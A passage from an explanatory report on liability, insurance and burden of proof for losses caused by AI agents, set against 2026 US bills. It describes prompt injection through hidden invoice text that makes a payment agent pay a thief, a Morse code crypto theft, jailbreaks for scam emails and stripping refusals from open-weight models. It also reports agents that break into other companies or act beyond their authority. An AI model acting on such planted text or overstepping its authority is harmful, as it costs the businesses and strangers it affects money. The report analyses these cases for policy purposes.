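| Assets at risk | Assumed: from $2,000 for a read-only customer to $250,000 for a financial one |
| Cost of a human review | Assumed from wages: $20 to $220 |
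| Size of losses | Assumed, then compared with 31 public events |
| Types of loss | Compared with 10,037 public cyber incidents, which do not show how often agents fail |

In the simulation, a flat price for every customer differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. Flat pricing overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per run and undercharged financial customers by up to $55,000. This supports the view that a model's name is a poor basis for a premium. The $569 error is less impressive than it looks because the researchers generated each simulated agent's actions from the same failure probability that the trace-based price was meant to estimate, with some random noise added.

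The risk score was less accurate on real runs. Given one failed and one successful coding run, it ranked the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but does not confirm the dollar amounts.

Xu and colleagues also estimated the effect of holding an action for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. Reviewing 18.8% of the real coding runs reduced the average loss in the worst 5% by 72%. Accurate premiums alone did not reduce this loss, since they only move it to the insurer.

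With the margin for uncertainty used in the database example, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. A margin more than three times as large raised that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers would buy at that price. These figures leave out the insurer's own capital and any *reinsurance* (insurance for insurers), so a real insurer would fail less often.

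Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer can justify such prices only for agents with a fixed role and limited permissions. An agent that pays approved suppliers builds up a history of comparable tasks, while a general assistant may do something different every day.

### Paying when an agent breaks a promise

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to pay customers without investigating the cause. For the payment agent, it would work as follows.

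1. The agent's seller makes a promise that a program can check, such as "no payment to an account outside this list", and sets a payout of, say, $50,000.
2. The seller deposits at least that amount in a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that releases money only under fixed conditions. The contract also stores a digital fingerprint of the promise, so the seller cannot change it unnoticed.
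3. As the agent works, recording software logs each tool call and its result. It signs a fingerprint of the log before and after every call and sends it to the customer. The seller keeps the full log.
4. A customer who believes the agent broke the promise files a challenge, together with a bond that it loses if the challenge fails.
5. The seller has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints and runs the check. If the agent broke the promise, the contract pays the customer and returns the bond. The customer also wins if the log is missing or someone has altered it.

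The signed fingerprints make it hard for either side to alter the log in its own favor afterwards. This protection depends on the seller having installed the recording software honestly, which the design assumes. Recording costs less than a cent per session and adds less than a tenth of a second to each tool call.

Despite its name, the scheme is closer to a warranty than to insurance. The seller puts up its own money, so the risk isn't spread over many policyholders, and customers have to wait if the deposit runs out.

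Hua and colleagues tested the checks on 709 benchmark runs in which agents had broken a rule or fallen for an attack. The checks caught 63.6% of these runs, and 79.8% after the researchers changed some of the software to record permissions and similar facts in a fixed format. The checks falsely flagged 6.7% of the other runs before the change and 7.4% after.

The checks caught a much larger share of attacks than of faults, which the averages don't show. They caught 93% of the successful prompt injections. In customer service tasks with no planted attack, they caught only 18% of the runs in which the agent broke company policy, and 60% after the change. An attacker's account is easy to spot because it is not on the approved list, whereas a customer's consent to a refund may exist only as a sentence in a conversation. The checks could also miss the ambiguous invoice. If the supplier's old account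 is still on the approved list, the agent kept its promise by paying it, so the company gets nothing.

### Whether a broken promise removes the need for a cause

The cause hardly matters for the payout itself. Hua and colleagues discuss two real cryptocurrency transfers. One is the Morse code attack, which took about $150,000. The other is apparently the mistaken transfer described earlier, in which an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent all its tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A cap on payments or a list of approved recipients would have flagged both transfers without anyone having to establish whether there was an attacker.

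The same question arises when the seller decides how much to deposit. The prototype does not calculate the deposit from expected claims. A seller who wanted to would have to forecast how often the agent will break its promises, which for attacks depends on what attackers do next.

Attribution also matters when the customer is the attacker. Hua and colleagues would pay a customer who tricks the agent on purpose, because an agent should keep its promises whatever a user writes. A seller may choose to promise that much. But a customer with a reliable jailbreak could then collect $50,000 without having lost anything, and try again in a new session. An ordinary insurer would refuse such a claim, but to do so it would have to show who caused the violation. A dishonest seller could use the same method to empty the deposit before genuine customers file their claims.

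A payout is also poor evidence of what happened, because the customer wins whenever the log is missing. An incident database that copied the verdicts would count every case with a missing log as a broken promise. After a payout, the seller still has to find the cause before it can repair the agent.

### Whether insurance can reduce attacks

Insurers can reduce harm, for example by charging careless customers more or by refusing to cover an agent without certain safeguards. Insurance can also increase harm through *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. Trout argues that insurance might reduce accidents caused by injurers or victims, but not intentional attacks or misuse, because people cannot insure themselves against the consequences of harm they intend to cause.

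No premium will make a thief more careful, and as Weil and colleagues point out, malicious users often could not pay damages anyway. But the company whose agent paid the thief did not intend the theft. For the company, a stranger's attack is as much an accident as an error over an ambiguous invoice. It can insure against both, and its insurer can require a phone call to the supplier before the agent pays a new account, which would prevent the theft.

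Trout's argument allows for this, since Trout mentions accidents on the part of victims. Later in the article, Trout makes the weaker claim that insurers face "significant additional hurdles" when losses involve crime. One hurdle is that insurance can encourage criminals. Kidnappers, and criminals who lock up a company's data, may demand more from a victim who has ransom insurance. An invoice thief takes the money without negotiating, so the victim's insurance should make less difference. The scheme of Hua and colleagues is more vulnerable to this problem, because the size of each deposit is public and anyone who can make the agent break its promise knows how much there is to collect.

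Cyber insurance gives some evidence that insurers can reduce losses from attacks. Trout and colleagues compared insurers by *loss ratio*, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. During the surge in ransomware of 2020 and 2021, the gap between the best and worst quarters of the market widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. They attribute this partly to better security requirements and advice. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy.

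Neither comparison proves that insurance prevented attacks. An insurer can get a low loss ratio by choosing safer customers or charging more, and companies that buy insurance may already be more careful. Still, the results are some evidence against the view that insurers can do nothing about crime.

Attackers can respond to an insurer's rules by switching targets. If an insurer makes all its customers confirm new account numbers by phone, thieves may send their tampered invoices to companies that don't. The insurer's claims would fall while the total number of thefts stayed the same. Model faults do not shift in this way, because preventing one company's agent from misreading a footer does not cause another company's agent to misread one. To learn whether its rules had prevented thefts or only redirected them, an insurer would have to count thefts from companies it does not insure.

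## Who should bear the cost

Insurance and contracts shift a loss between parties, but legislators and judges decide who bears it first. They could leave the $50,000 loss with the company whose agent paid it, make the developer whose model followed the white text cover it, or repay the company from a fund supported by every AI business. Some of these rules work only if a court can tell an attack from a model fault, while others hardly depend on that distinction.

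### What a good rule should achieve

A liability rule has four main aims. It should give people a reason to prevent harm when they can do so at reasonable cost, compensate victims, be fair, so that wrongdoers pay before innocent people do, and be cheap to run. If the two sides in the payment case each spend $30,000 on lawyers and experts, they spend $60,000 to decide who bears a $50,000 loss.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a federal judge, treated three of these aims as costs to be added up: the cost of accidents and of avoiding them, the extra hardship when a loss falls on someone who cannot absorb it, and the cost of running the system. He treated justice as a limit, so a rule that reduced the total could still be unacceptable if it was unjust.

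### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi proposed placing a loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can avoid it at the lowest cost. That party then decides whether a precaution is worth the cost, so the judge does not have to work out what proper care would have been.

In the earlier example, phoning suppliers about new bank details cost the company an average of 40 cents per invoice. If a more robust model would have cost more than that, the company was the cheapest avoider of the theft. If someone had poisoned the model's training data, the cheapest avoider would almost certainly have been the developer, because the company could not have inspected the data.

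The idea is harder to apply when two parties should both take care. In another invented example, attacks on one deployer's agent cause an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Care by the developer costs $20,000 and cuts the loss by 60%. Care by the deployer costs $10,000 and halves whatever loss remains.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
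| Developer only | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Deployer only | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Both | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The total cost is lowest, at 50, when both the developer and the deployer take care. If the law puts all losses from attacks on deployers, the developer bears none of the loss and so has no reason to spend 20 on care. The deployer spends 10 to cut its loss from 100 to 50, and the total is 60. If the law instead puts all losses on developers, the developer spends 20 to cut its loss from 100 to 40, the deployer spends nothing, and the total is again 60.

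A deployer that bears the losses could contract to pay the developer for taking care. The deployer would gain 30 from that care and the developer would spend 20 on it, so both would be better off at any price in between. In practice, a small firm accepts the developer's standard terms and cannot easily check whether the developer took the care. An injured stranger has no contract with either of them.

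A negligence rule can also result in a total cost of 50. Suppose the developer pays only if it failed to take proper care, and the deployer bears every other loss. If the deployer takes care, the developer will spend 20 on care to avoid liability of 50. The deployer will then spend 10 on care, because doing so cuts its own loss from 40 to 20.

This works only if the court can set the right standard and find out whether the developer met it. Suppose a deployer can prove a developer's carelessness less than 40% of the time. A careless developer then expects to pay less than 20 (40% of 50), so it skips the care and the total goes back up to 60.

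A third rule makes the developer pay for the whole loss unless the deployer was careless. The deployer spends 10 to avoid bearing a loss of 40, and the developer spends 20 to reduce its liability from 50 to 20. The total is again 50, but the court has to judge only the deployer's care. It is usually easier to find out whether a firm phoned its suppliers than whether a developer trained its model well enough, so missing evidence should be less of a problem under this rule.

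With these figures, shared care is best because both precautions are effective. If the deployer's care removed only a tenth of the remaining loss, it would not be worth its cost of 10, and making the developer bear the whole loss would give the best result.

### Negligence and strict liability compared

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two main rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under *strict liability*, whoever causes the harm pays even if they were careful. If courts work well, either rule gives people who might cause harm a reason to take proper care, but the rules differ in how they affect how much of the activity people do. Trout uses the example of driving, where care is how cautiously someone drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive.

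Under negligence, a careful injurer pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do less of the activity. Suppose the developer and the deployer in the example together spend 30 on care, and the remaining loss of 20 falls on strangers. If the agent earned the two companies 40 before those costs, they would use it, although its full cost is 50. Under strict liability they would bear the whole 50 and would not use it.

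Under strict liability, victims who can always expect compensation have little reason to limit their own exposure. Shavell showed that no liability rule leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. The argument for strict liability is therefore strongest when an agent harms a stranger who had no part in using it, and weaker when the victim is a business that chose to give an agent access to its bank account.

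### Strict liability for developers

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues in a one-page case for a model law that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence about design, training and safety choices. If the group is right about the evidence, many claims could fall below the 40% threshold in the example, and carelessness would save developers money.

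Strict liability also covers harm that care cannot prevent. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The robust model in the earlier example still misdirected 2% of tampered invoices. A negligence rule could leave those losses with people who did nothing wrong. Strict liability would spare them from having to show whether the model or an attacker was mainly to blame.

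The main objection to always making the developer pay is that deployers would have little reason to be careful. A deployer could let an agent make payments of any size and never phone a supplier to check, and the developer would rarely know. Allowing the developer to use the deployer's carelessness as a defence would address this, but it would bring back some of the argument over fault.

Limiting the rule to certain kinds of harm also helps. The Future of Life Institute's version applies to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, and Weil and colleagues recommend strict liability only for a subset of AI harms. A single deployer can do little to prevent a catastrophe that starts in the model itself, so relieving it of liability would weaken prevention only slightly.

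Catastrophes raise another difficulty because a company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has less reason to fear losses beyond that amount. Weil and colleagues would require insurance for some uses of AI. For risks too large to insure, they would expand *punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's actual loss. A developer whose agent nearly caused a disaster could then owe a large sum while it could still pay.

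### Negligence for developers

Under a negligence rule, a developer has a reason to take care, because it does not pay for a thief's crime if it has met the standard of care. The deployer still has a reason to check payments. Judges can raise the standard as defences improve, without waiting for new legislation. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply established principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

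A court can set the standard more easily than it could a few years ago, because published tests let it compare a developer's safeguards with those of competitors.

But courts are slow, so a ruling in 2029 on what counted as proper care in 2026 may be little help in judging the agents companies use by then. Negligence also requires a court to examine how a developer trained and tested its model, which is the evidence victims find hardest to obtain.

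Ohm combines the two rules. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. This division seems sensible because an injured person is usually less able than a business to protect themselves by contract.

### Liability for deployers

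The deployer knows what its agent can access and how much a mistake would cost. It can cap payments, hold transfers to new accounts and decide not to use an agent at all. Employers already pay for what their employees do wrong in the course of their work, and Weil and colleagues consider it plausible that courts could extend this rule to AI agents acting for a user or a designer. If a clerk at a bookkeeping firm fell for a fake invoice, the client would expect the firm to be responsible, and it is hard to see why replacing the clerk with software should leave the client worse off.

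That is a good reason to let the client claim from the firm, but it doesn't mean the firm should bear the loss in the end. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which have little ability to test or repair the model.

The two-party example understates this problem because a developer's care usually protects many customers. If that care still costs 20 but protects ten such deployers equally well, it costs 2 per deployer, and the lowest possible total falls from 50 to 32 per deployer. A rule that puts all losses on deployers would still give a total of 60 per deployer, since none of them can make the developer take that care.

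### Liability for users who jailbreak

A person who jailbreaks a model to write scam emails intends the harm, and few people would object to making that person pay. Holding developers liable for everything determined users do could also make models less useful to everyone else. Hugging Face found during its own investigation that filters meant to stop attackers can block defenders too.

Collecting the money is difficult because many such users disappear or have none. The prospect of a lawsuit is therefore unlikely to deter them.

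If only the user were liable, the developer would also have little financial reason to make jailbreaks harder. Models already differ widely in how hard they are to jailbreak, and a rule that ignored this difference would fail to prevent many avoidable incidents.

A better rule would hold the user liable for the whole loss, but also let the victim collect from a developer whose safeguards fell below a reasonable standard. The developer could then try to recover the money from the user. This rule would suit cases where users harm others, but not cases where they harm only themselves.

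### A compulsory fund

A fund could pay victims without anyone having to establish whether an attacker was involved. New Zealand has had a scheme like this for accidental injuries since 1974. It pays whether or not anyone was at fault, and in exchange injured people give up most rights to sue for compensation. The United States has a narrower programme for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. Some injuries are presumed to be caused by the vaccine if they appear within a set time.

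A similar fund for AI could charge developers and deployers a levy and pay for losses that agents cause. Victims would be paid sooner and would not need the agent's context window as evidence. They would be paid even if the attacker disappeared or had no money.

However, a fund would do little to encourage prevention if everyone paid the same levy. In the two-party example, neither company would save anything by taking care, because the fund would cover the loss and the levy would stay the same. The total cost would be 100, higher than under any of the other rules.

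The fund could charge careless companies more, but then it would have to find out why losses happened, at least on average. Victims would still be better off, because they would no longer have to wait for the answer. The fund could also investigate a sample of claims thoroughly and leave the rest unclassified, which an individual court cannot do.

Fraud is another problem, as it is for the deposit-backed promises described earlier. A fund that paid without asking about causes would pay a company that had planted the instruction in its own invoice. The fund would still have to decide whether an AI agent caused the loss, so some disputes would be about that instead.

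Trout's narrower proposal would legally require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a *mutual* (an insurer owned by its customers). Trout thinks this would work best alongside no-fault liability or a rule that makes one designated party responsible. The proposal leaves out routine losses because competition and ordinary liability already give companies more reason to prevent those than catastrophic ones. The same reasoning counts against a fund to compensate for every misdirected payment, though people with serious injuries may still need a fund.

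### Making the holder of the logs prove an attack

A simpler reform would change only the burden of proof. Whoever holds an agent's logs would have to prove that an attack caused the harm; otherwise, the court would treat the incident as a model fault. This goes further than the European presumptions described earlier, which help a claimant prove a defect but do not presume that there was no attacker.

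In the earlier example of a year with 10 attacks and 30 model faults, if companies with good logs could prove 8 of the attacks, the court would treat the other 2 as faults under the proposed rule. If outsiders instead had to prove that there was no attack, and could do so for half of the faults, the court would treat the other 15 as attacks. The proposed rule makes fewer mistakes in this example, partly because most of the incidents are faults, but mainly because the party with the evidence has to produce it.

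The rule would give a company that wants to blame an attacker a good reason to save the context window. The burden should fall on whoever controls the system and could reasonably have kept logs. If it fell only on whoever holds logs, a company could easily escape it by keeping none.

Courts would also need to decide what counts as proof. Malicious text in a log should not be enough without controlled re-runs showing that the text made the harm more likely. Even then, the company controls the evidence, so the other side needs a chance to inspect the original records and repeat the re-runs.

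Some companies that were attacked would lose because they could not prove it. A careful company might save all its records and still fail to detect a new method of hiding instructions. This outcome is easier to accept if the company is insured, but it would be unfair to treat a failure to prove an attack as evidence of carelessness.

A full context window can contain medical details, private emails or a client's bank records. Keeping complete logs of this data for years in case of a lawsuit would create a target for thieves, and could conflict with European data protection law, which requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. A digital fingerprint of a log would show whether anyone had altered it without revealing its contents.

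A reasonable compromise would be to save the full context only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. The company could encrypt those records and delete them after a fixed period unless someone reported a problem. The period would have to be longer than the six months in the EU's AI Act if people usually discover losses later than that.

A small deployer, such as a bookkeeping firm with five employees, may not know what its agent records, and the developer may hold the only copy of the model's requests and responses. Re-running the agent might cost a few dollars, but an expert who can defend the result in court costs far more. If the firm still bore the burden of proof, it would in effect be strictly liable for attacks.

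Exempting small firms would leave their clients without evidence. A better rule would require the agent's supplier to turn on adequate recording by default and give the firm deploying the agent a usable copy of the records. The firm would then have to prove an attack only if it had received an agent with such recording and had turned the recording off or deleted the records. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard is a step in this direction, since it would include logs fit for an investigation in the developer's duty of care.

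Reforming the burden of proof matters only where blaming an attacker changes who pays. If a developer is liable for failing to stop a foreseeable theft, proving the theft does not excuse the developer. The burden of proof matters more under contracts and insurance policies that treat attacks and model faults differently.

### The US government's turn to existing law

In autumn 2026, the Trump administration chose to rely on existing liability law instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Bessent refused AI companies a "liability shield" and said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging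 Face intrusion.

On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The task force threatened consequences but did not specify them (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump had said that the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

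Legal experts raised several objections, one of which is that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, requires proof of intent. Criminal law therefore fits attacks by people much better than it fits model faults. The thief who hides text in an invoice clearly acts with intent. An agent that breaks into another company during a test may have no intent that the law recognises, and its developer may not have wanted the break-in. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a rogue agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its authority. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats the developer's liability under the Act as an open question after the OpenAI incident and a similar disclosure by Anthropic.

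Another objection is that nobody knows how courts would divide responsibility. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, as calling it "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Courts have few precedents, and both the developer and the deployer shape what an agent does.

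Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted by Stanciuc). In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

The gap is real but probably narrower than that warning suggests. Ohm told the Senate that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both support civil claims. A company that carelessly let its agents out of a test could be liable for negligence even without intent. The gap is widest when the company was careful, or when the victim lost only money and courts in the victim's state don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. Bessent's promise that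 creators will be liable is too broad in both situations.

### The main bills

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. On 1 October, Graham (2026) described it as already introduced in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, but LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act was still a draft that month, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The AI LEAD Act dates from 2025. The Future of Life Institute has also written a model product liability law for states to adopt.

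| Proposal | When the developer pays | Treatment of misuse by others |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reckless design, including a failure to limit a model's hacking skills reasonably | Users pay for reckless deployment and face criminal penalties for using an agent to commit crimes |
| CLAIM Act | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | The developer's care is no defence, so disputes would centre on who caused the harm |
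| AI LEAD Act | Defective design, failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Deployers are liable if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it |
| Model state law | A defect in the model | The developer stays responsible unless a third party alters the model substantially and unforeseeably |

The Hawley–Murphy bill concerns hacking. It would help a company in Hugging Face's position if the company could show recklessness, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. The bill would not obviously help with the $50,000 payment, because the hijacked agent did not break into anything.

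The CLAIM Act would help victims the most. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the Act is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Even if victims no longer had to prove that a developer was careless, they would still have to prove that it caused the harm. The developer could then argue that a criminal's act was a superseding cause, unless the final text rules that out.

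The AI LEAD Act distinguishes only indirectly between a user's misuse and an outsider's attack. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary defines a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates" the product, including for personal use. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to harm another person would therefore seem to be a deployer, and liable for intentional misuse. A thief who plants text in an invoice that a company's AI agent reads does not clearly use or operate the agent, and the company has not misused it on purpose. That leaves the developer as the main target of a liability claim.

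The Act would also let a deployer ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would protect small firms, but they could have less reason to check payments if they faced no other claims. A broader Senate bill, which the same law firm describes in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, would treat deployers as developers if they misuse a system and would provide for joint and several liability. It covers financial harm, so it could apply to the $50,000.

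Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, objects that the AI LEAD Act relies on chatbot lawsuits in which no court has yet found anyone liable. This is a fair warning against treating allegations as facts, but legislators need not wait for a verdict to clarify who can be sued.

Under the Future of Life Institute's model state law, the tampered invoice would not relieve the developer of liability, because the hidden text changes the AI model's input, not the model itself. Open-weight models are the harder case. People routinely retrain them to remove their refusals, so a developer could hardly call that unforeseeable and might stay liable for versions it no longer controls. The model law also voids contracts that pass a leading developer's liability on to other businesses.

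*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators on a separate Senate draft wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care resembles negligence, so victims might gain a uniform national standard but lose stricter state rules. They would lose more if the final wording overrode ordinary state tort law, on which most claims now rest, as well as laws written for AI. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
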